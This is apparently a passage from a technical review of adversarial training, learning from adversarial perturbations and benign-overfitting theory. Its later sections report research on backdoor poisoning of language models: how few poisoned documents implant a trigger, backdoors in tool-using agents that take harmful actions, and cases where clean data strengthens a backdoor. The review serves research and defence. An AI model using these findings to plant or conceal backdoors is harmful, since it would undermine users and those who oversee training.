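In all ten runs, the attacked class was more robust than under full adversarial training. For birds, robust accuracy was 80%, compared with 53% under full adversarial training. The two-point linear example showed the same pattern. Compared with attacking both points, attacking only one left that point further from the boundary and the other point closer to it. Part of the attacked class's gain may therefore come from moving the boundary closer to the other classes.

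Larger attacks reduced the transfer. When only cats were attacked, robust accuracy on the other classes was 58.0% for attacks of size 0.25 and 12.0% for size 1.

Perturbing the classes that are hard to classify generally protected the other classes best. Losch and colleagues measured difficulty by the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. By this measure, cats and dogs are the hardest classes in CIFAR-10, and cars and trucks are the easiest. The advantage of choosing hard classes shrank on larger datasets. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, choosing classes at random worked about as well.

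Another experiment added an eleventh class to CIFAR-10 and attacked only that class. With 2,500 images of rodents, less than 5% of the training data, robust accuracy on the ten original classes reached 33.3%.

### Attacking a fraction of the examples

Attacking individual training images chosen from all classes gives much higher robust accuracy than attacking a whole class. Attacking the hardest 10% of training images gives a robust accuracy of 52.1% over the whole test set, while attacking all the cats gives 39.0%. The table shows how the CIFAR-10 results change as the attacked fraction grows, always starting with the hardest images.

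| Training images attacked | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 69.0% | 89.2% |

Attacking a tenth of the images gives three quarters of the robust accuracy reached by attacking all of them, and going from half of the images to all of them adds less than three points. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, attacking half of the images also came very close to full adversarial training. The fraction clearly matters for these networks, at least up to about one half, whereas the margins guaranteed by the linear theorems do not depend on it as long as r is below γ.

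Training can also make a network more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images. The TRADES training objective has an adjustable penalty on the difference between a network's predictions for an image and for its attacked version. With a strong penalty and 10% of the training images attacked, the network reached 57.2% robust accuracy and 87.0% clean accuracy.

Attacking the easiest images first gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking the hardest first, but attacking a random selection did about as well as attacking the hardest on all three datasets. The results only partly support the view that the images nearest the boundary matter most, even though those images determine the maximum-margin separator in the linear case. Losch and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the attacked images matters more than their distance from the boundary.

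In a second set of experiments, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell to zero when only the hardest 10% of training images were attacked. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the particular attack used in training but not a stronger one. Using more, smaller steps in the training attack reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Robust accuracy did not collapse when the attacked images were chosen at random or were easy ones.

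### Giving the attacked images more weight

If A is small, its images contribute only a small part of the total loss, and the network may learn little from them. Losch and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on the attacked images by a constant. To test the effect in transfer learning, they froze a network after adversarial training on some classes of CIFAR-100, replaced its last layer with a small new classifier, and trained only that classifier on CIFAR-10.

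With ten of the 100 classes attacked and no extra weight, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8%. Multiplying the loss of the attacked images by nine, so that the attacked classes (A) and the rest (B) carried equal total weight, raised it to 30%. Doubling the multiplier to 18 improved the transfer further. For larger sets A, the multiplier was gradually reduced, to about 1.1 for 90 classes.

With the extra weight, attacking about 30% of the source images matched or nearly matched full adversarial training on the new task. This held for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-200 to two other image datasets. But the heavy weighting reduced both clean and robust accuracy on the unattacked classes of the original task. The network had evidently learned robust features that a new classifier could use, but its own last layer fit those classes poorly.

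### Choosing the points during training

Attacking fewer points began as a way to save computing time, since a multi-step attack on every image makes training several times slower. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) repeatedly choose a subset whose weighted gradient is close to the gradient of the full adversarial loss, and train only on this subset until the next selection. For a convex loss, they prove that the remaining gap to the lowest possible loss has one part that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps and another that is proportional to the average error in the gradient.

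Neural networks do not have a convex loss, so the method needs experimental support. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, training on half of the images took about half as long as full training and reached a robust accuracy of 45.2%, compared with 41.4%. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell from 44.2% to 41.5%. On a dataset of house numbers, using 30% of the images lowered robust accuracy from 53.0% to 50.4%. Using less data therefore does not always improve robust accuracy.

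In one comparison, adding the left-out images back as clean examples raised clean accuracy from 80.7% to 84.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.2% to 40.1%. Clean examples can therefore reduce robustness even when the attacked subset stays the same size. The method must build adversarial examples for the whole dataset each time it selects a subset, so these results do not show how a network behaves on images that are never attacked.

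In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) instead select 25% of the images in each batch to attack, favouring those for which the network's output for the correct class is close to its highest output for any other class. The gap between these two outputs measures how undecided the network is, not a distance in input space. The loss is the average loss on the attacked images plus a multiple of the average loss on the whole clean batch. Each attacked image therefore counts four times as much in its average as it would if the whole batch were attacked. This resembles the extra weight that Losch and colleagues gave to A.

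On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 and an attack of 40 steps, the results were as follows.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Attack a random 25% | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Attack 25%, favouring images near the boundary | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Attack all images | 78.7% | 38.0% |

On handwritten digits, the order was the same but the differences were smaller. Robust accuracy was 89.0% for the random choice, 91.3% for images near the boundary and 91.1% for full training.

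This appears to contradict Losch and colleagues, who found that a random choice worked about as well as an informed one. But two results make the CIFAR-10 comparison less trustworthy. Attacking fewer images normally raises clean accuracy, yet the random choice has a clean accuracy seven points below full training, so that run may have gone badly for some other reason. The network trained without attacks should also have a robust accuracy near zero at this attack size, but it doesn't, so the test attack may have been weak.

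Training time on CIFAR-10 also fell by less than the fraction suggests, from 256 minutes to 199, or 22%. The method draws a new subset for every batch, so almost every image is attacked at some point. An image with an average chance of selection has a probability of less than one in a million of going 50 epochs without being attacked. The result is therefore about how often each image needs to be attacked, and it remains open whether some images never need to be.

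### Changing the share of clean examples

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) train a network that receives the attack size as an extra input. During training, they draw this size at random from 0 (a clean image), 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They then raise the probability of drawing a clean image from 20% to 50% and lower the probability of drawing 8/255 from 20% to 12.5%.

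The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a standard network (ResNet-18) and a much wider one (WideResNet-28-10). The test attack took 20 steps with changes of up to 8/255, and the network was given the correct attack size.

| Clean share in training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.1% | 43.5% | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| 33% | 92.8% | 44.9% | 94.6% | 46.6% |
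| 43% | 93.9% | 45.2% | 94.4% | 45.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 44.2% | 94.9% | 43.7% |

Increasing the clean share made little difference to the smaller network's robust accuracy, but each increase lowered the wider network's by one to two points. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy hardly changed for either network, while clean accuracy rose by three to four points. These results again suggest that training with a modest share of strong attacks provides most, but not always all, of the robustness that can be measured by attacking the network.

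The choice of test attack matters more than any of these differences. Under the 20-step attack at 8/255, the ResNet-18 with the extra input reached 45.2%, compared with 43.1% for an ordinary network trained only on attacks of that size. Under AutoAttack, it fell to 25.3%, while the ordinary network reached 31.3%. For the wider network, the corresponding AutoAttack figures were 24.5% and 37.5%. Hou and Liu tested different clean shares only under the weaker attack, so the nearly flat results for ResNet-18 may not hold under a stronger one.

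Losch and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, so their results are the most reliable of this group. But they measured only average robustness, and only against known attacks.

### What a network can learn from perturbations alone

Adversarial perturbations come from a trained classifier and contain a great deal of what it has learned. The theorems on perturbed copies assume that a perturbation moves a point but carries no information, which is right for random noise because it is independent of the data.

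Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), using a training set in which almost every label looks wrong.

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and added a small perturbation that made the network predict this class. A perturbed dog might become a "cat" to the network but still look like a dog to a person.
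3. They gave the perturbed image the label of its target class.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. In a harder version, the target depended on the true class, so every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would then misclassify nearly every clean image, but the new network still classified 43.7% correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with class-dependent targets.

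Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse. A perturbation towards "cat" adds the non-robust features of cats, which also occur in real images of cats. In a companion experiment, they built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on this dataset without any attacks had considerable robust accuracy on the original test images.

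Other researchers qualified these results. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random targets can come from robust features that leak into the perturbations. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations from which a network cannot learn to classify clean images, so not every successful attack works through useful features.

### Adversarial and random perturbations of the same size

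A linear example shows why the direction of a perturbation matters so much. The 2,500 perpendicular points from the previous section have a maximum margin of 2, attained by the unit vector u. We give every point the wrong label and move it by 4 along u, towards the side of that label. This carries each point across the boundary, as an adversarial perturbation should.

The first gradient step from w = 0 is in the direction of the sum of the vectors y x, where y is the wrong label. The original points contribute −5,000u to this sum because all their labels are wrong. Each perturbation contributes 4u because its direction matches the label given to the point, and together the perturbations add 10,000u. The total is 5,000u, so w classifies every clean original by its true label, even though all the training labels are wrong.

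If each point instead moves by 4 in a random direction, the perturbations mostly cancel. Their sum is only about 200 long, so w stays close to −5,000u and misclassifies every clean original. The adversarial perturbations reverse w because they all share one direction, much like the trigger in a backdoor attack. In this example, they have to be longer than the maximum margin to reverse it.

### A theory of learning from perturbations

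Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for two-layer networks with leaky ReLU activation and nearly perpendicular training points. In the limit of training, such a network has the same decision boundary as the linear function

f(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ⟨xₙ,z⟩,

where the λₙ are positive weights of similar size. The strongest perturbation of length r against this boundary points along Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ or in the opposite direction. It is therefore a weighted sum of the whole training set.

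A second network trained on the perturbed points, with target labels tₙ, has a boundary where the following sum is zero:

(a weighted average of tₙ⟨xₙ,z⟩) + r · f(z)/‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖.

The first term comes from the images and their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as f(z), so it pushes the output toward the original classifier's answer. If the targets are random, the images' contributions to the first term largely cancel. For an input weakly related to many of the N training points, the first term is at most of order d/N and the second is of order d/√N. With 10,000 training points, the second is about 100 times larger, ignoring constants. The first term can still be larger for an input that closely resembles one training image and has little in common with the others.

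The theory also covers perturbations added to images of random noise. The noise contains no information about the classes, yet a network trained only on these images can classify natural images accurately. Even perturbations of a few pixels can carry enough information for this.

The theorem for natural images requires very small perturbations, of order at most √(d/N). A second paper by Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removes this limit and the assumption of perpendicular points. Its results hold for any data and any perturbation size, but the network must be so wide that its weights hardly change during training. A perturbation computed from a single gradient is then still a weighted sum of the training points, apart from a remainder of limited length.

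This may explain why robustness spreads between classes in the experiments of Losch and colleagues. An attack on a picture of a cat contains contributions from images of every class, so training the network to resist it may also reduce its sensitivity to patterns that matter for cars and trucks. However, the theory covers only two classes and a different way of labelling the perturbed images.

The second paper proves that the network trained on perturbations agrees with the original one on an input z if simplified versions of both networks give large enough outputs on z and those outputs have the same sign. The same-sign condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but one can check it from the training data without training either network. For the simplest loss, the width must also grow in proportion to d² and to the square of the training time. For CIFAR-10 images, d² alone is about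 9.4 million. In experiments with high-dimensional Gaussian data, however, about 100 neurons were enough.

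## Do real datasets and large models meet the conditions?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The theorem by Frei and colleagues on flipped labels requires on the order of n² log n dimensions for n training points. If every constant is 1, 50,000 images would need about 27 billion dimensions, and 3,072 dimensions would be enough for only about 30 images. When real data don't meet a theorem's conditions, the result may be false for those data or only unproved, because a proof may assume more than its conclusion needs.

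### Dimensions and overlaps

For linear classifiers, part of the dimension condition is unavoidable: the dimension must grow in proportion to n for the classifier to fit most random flips of a tenth of the labels. For example, linear classifiers can divide 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions into two classes in at most about e^11,600 ways, but there are more than e^16,200 ways to flip a tenth of the labels, so a linear classifier cannot fit most of them.

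The remaining factor of n log n comes from the proof. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, need only a constant times n dimensions for two-layer networks trained with the hinge loss. Their argument, which resembles the perceptron proof, shows that training ends with hidden weights at most a constant factor longer than the shortest linear classifier that gives every training point a score of at least 1.

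A network can keep its weights short only by using the signal. It then has to memorise noise only for the k flipped points, so the squared length of its weights grows in proportion to k. Without the signal, it would have to memorise all n points. The theorem requires the signal to make up at least order 1/k of an input's squared length. If the signal makes up less than order 1/d, the error rate on clean data is at least 1/8.

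CIFAR-10 also has too few dimensions for this theorem. The counting argument does not apply to networks, because they can have far more weights than an input has coordinates, so benign overfitting may still be possible there. Frei and colleagues note that researchers first observed it in trained networks, before any theory existed. But in Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin's experiment on handwritten sevens and nines, test error was lowest before the network began to fit the false labels, so fitting them did some harm.

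The older proofs use high dimension mainly to make inputs nearly perpendicular. They require the absolute values of a point's inner products with all the others to add up to a small fraction of its squared length. Raw images are far from meeting this condition. CIFAR-10's pixel values average about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Two images therefore typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and an image's inner products with the others add up to about 39,000 times its squared length.

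Subtracting the average image removes much of this overlap, but no preprocessing that keeps 3,072 dimensions can meet the condition. For any n vectors of equal length in d dimensions, the total overlap is on average at least n/d − 1 times the squared length, and this factor is 15 for CIFAR-10. Learned features don't solve the problem either, because the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 coordinates, which raises the factor to 97.

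The results depend on this condition less than the proofs do. Karhadkar and colleagues do not assume it, and Vardi and colleagues also found fragile networks in experiments that their theorem does not cover.

### Distances between classes

Theorems on perturbed points require classes to be far enough apart, and the classes in image datasets are well separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes, where distance is the largest change in any single pixel value. A classifier's boundary must pass between the two closest images, so its margin cannot exceed half this distance.

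| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Usual attack size | Largest possible margin, in attack sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.031 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

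Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are separated, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member has a margin of half the distance between the classes. This classifier is generally not linear, and training may not find it. In experiments, they found large gaps between training and test accuracy with robust training methods, so they attribute the loss of accuracy to the methods rather than to the data.

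For the linear theorems, the distances give only an upper limit on γ. A linear classifier has to separate the convex hulls of the classes, which may overlap even if no two images are close.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports Euclidean distances, which can be compared with the attacks of size 0.5 in the experiments by Losch and colleagues. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distance between images of different classes is 3.61, which permits a margin of up to 1.8. In a set of traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.90, which limits the margin to 0.45, so no classifier could withstand attacks of size 0.5 on every image.

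Some proofs about adversarial training of wide networks require any two training points to be more than two attack radii apart, even if they share a label. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) checks the distances for 500 random CIFAR-10 images and finds that probably only a very small fraction have a very close neighbour. Separation between points with the same label matters only for the proof, since two identical pictures of a cat don't harm a classifier.

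The covering argument for random copies and the early-stopping theorem both need tight clusters. CIFAR-10 seems to have few of them, yet protection spread to unattacked images in the experiments by Losch and colleagues.

### Step sizes and layers

With 3,072 dimensions and constants of 1, the theorem by Frei and colleagues requires a step size of at most about 10⁻⁷, and the theorem by Li, Fang and colleagues on per-coordinate attacks requires one of at most about 10⁻²⁴. Image classifiers often start training with a step size of 0.1. For linear classifiers, the theorem by Feng and Paudice holds without this limit, and they cite an earlier proof that also avoids it for clean training under some additional assumptions.

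If a loss has curvature c in some direction, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηc. The distance shrinks only if c is below 2/η, and proofs usually choose η small enough to guarantee this. In ordinary network training, however, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. In adversarial training, Feng and Paudice found that the largest curvature first rose, then oscillated on a downward trend and ended far below 2/η. This held for several architectures, datasets and attacks, so small-step theory may describe the later stages of adversarial training better than those of ordinary training.

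Most of the network theorems also cover only one hidden layer, and several keep the output weights fixed. Lyu and Li allow any depth and train every layer, but their result concerns only the normalised margin. Neither a single hidden layer nor fixed output weights seems essential to the broader effects, since deep networks also learn true labels before false ones, and attacking part of their training data also protects the rest.

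### A fixed number of documents

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the public web. If a model could tolerate a fixed fraction of poisoned documents, an attacker would need more poisoned documents as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

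Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs for each of the 24 combinations produced 72 models. The poisoning was meant to create a simple backdoor, where the model produces gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The backdoor was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's on its standard training set.

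In a second experiment, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate gradient steps. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

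The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Why clean data may offer little resistance

Manoj and Blum's theorem on backdoors already has this form, because the number of altered points it requires does not depend on the number of clean ones. Gradient weights may explain why. Suppose the clean inputs are μ with label +1 and −μ with label −1, where μ has length 1. The altered points are −μ plus a perpendicular trigger of length 1, labeled +1. Training starts at w = 0 and makes one pass through the data, one point at a time, with the logistic loss and a step size of 0.1. The altered points are spread evenly through the data.

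Clean points have no component along the trigger, so they never reduce the weight that w gives it. They do raise the scores of clean inputs, which the trigger has to overcome, but those scores grow only logarithmically with the number of clean points, because the gradient weights of fitted points shrink. About 110 altered points are enough for the trigger to change the prediction when there are one million clean points, and about 140 when there are 20 million. When the prediction first changes, the margin on the clean data is still 0.71, compared with a maximum of 1.

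Real inputs vary in every direction, including the trigger's, so a large weight on the trigger also changes the scores of clean points. This makes the trigger harder to learn. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves such a model exactly, using Gaussian clusters and a squared loss. For a linear classifier and a small poisoned fraction ρ, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate is proportional to ρ^(−1/2). If the classifier can also learn a nonlinear feature aligned with the trigger, it is proportional to ρ^(−1/4). In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by order ρ².

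If the clean data grows 20-fold and the number of altered points stays the same, the trigger must become 4.5 times as strong for the linear classifier but only 2.1 times as strong with the learned feature. Feature learning therefore brings the theory closer to the experiments, but under the theory, a trigger of fixed strength still needs more altered documents as the clean data grows. In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every poisoned fraction.

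*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a related high-dimensional model, in which a trigger of a given length works best along the direction where the clean data varies least. Making the trigger longer helps only up to a point, because once the altered points are well separated, their gradient weights shrink and the classifier aligns less with the trigger.

### Other models and behaviours

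Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not a universal threshold of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs designed to plant a backdoor in a model that calls software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned fraction increased. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

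*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that making models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. Anthropic, which took part in the original study, also limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution with a more complex backdoor, meant to make a software agent take a harmful action after a trigger. The team trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, including the poisoned documents, and then used clean data to turn them into agents. For one type of trigger, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts.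 With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, it did so on 1.4% of prompts. Each percentage comes from a single model. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their fraction.

The backdoor survived clean post-training, which answers a question that Souly and colleagues left open. Larger models were also more vulnerable. With a different trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the success rate over 32 attempts rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 93% at 4 billion.

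### When clean data strengthens the attack

More clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number sequences generated by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the same name, the trigger, and none of the sequences contained German. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. After they added 100,000 clean number sequences without the trigger, it answered in German for 72% of questions with the trigger and none without it.

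The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label 7, plus clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

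Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned language data, the trigger always occurs together with the task of continuing a number sequence, so training can attribute the unwanted behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task rule this out and leave only the trigger. The model predicts that the fraction of the behaviour that appears on prompts with the trigger is

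L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger.

With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raises L from 0.03 to 0.76. Even unlimited clean data cannot raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p). This ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, n_p, not on their share, and is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.14 for 250.

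The poisoned fraction still matters in some settings. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on human preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In their own experiments, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. The optimiser also matters, since the German backdoor never appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam. Theorems about plain gradient descent may therefore not carry over to language models.

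### Which guarantees a fixed count affects

The theorems on malicious noise bound the error rate on clean inputs when the corrupted fraction is within the tolerated limit. A model with a backdoor can stay within that bound, because clean inputs almost never contain the trigger. The findings of Souly and colleagues therefore do not contradict those theorems, which do not cover language models anyway. The findings do show that keeping the poisoned fraction small does not prevent a backdoor. A model with a backdoor can also keep a large average normalised margin, the quantity used in the theorems on flipped labels, because that average is taken over clean inputs too.

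The linear theorems on perturbed points with correct labels give a stronger guarantee. If the perturbations are small enough, these theorems give a lower bound on the distance from every original point to the decision boundary, and no trigger shorter than that bound can change the prediction on any of these points. Text has no natural equivalent of a short Euclidean distance, so the guarantee does not apply directly to trigger phrases.

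Even in language models, the poisoned fraction ρ remains a useful measure for overall performance on clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The increase was approximately proportional to a power of ρ, with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time.

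With a smooth loss, the damage would normally grow as ρ², because corruption shifts the solution in proportion to ρ, and a small shift away from a minimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues obtain exponents lower than 2 from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of these examples reduces the damage from poison but also discards some of that information. If the probability of a value above t falls like t^(−3), the paper's model gives an exponent of 0.6 when the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, and 1.33 when data is far more plentiful than dimensions. Cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth would then divide the damage by about 16 in the first case and 460 in the second, compared with 10,000 for an exponent of 2.
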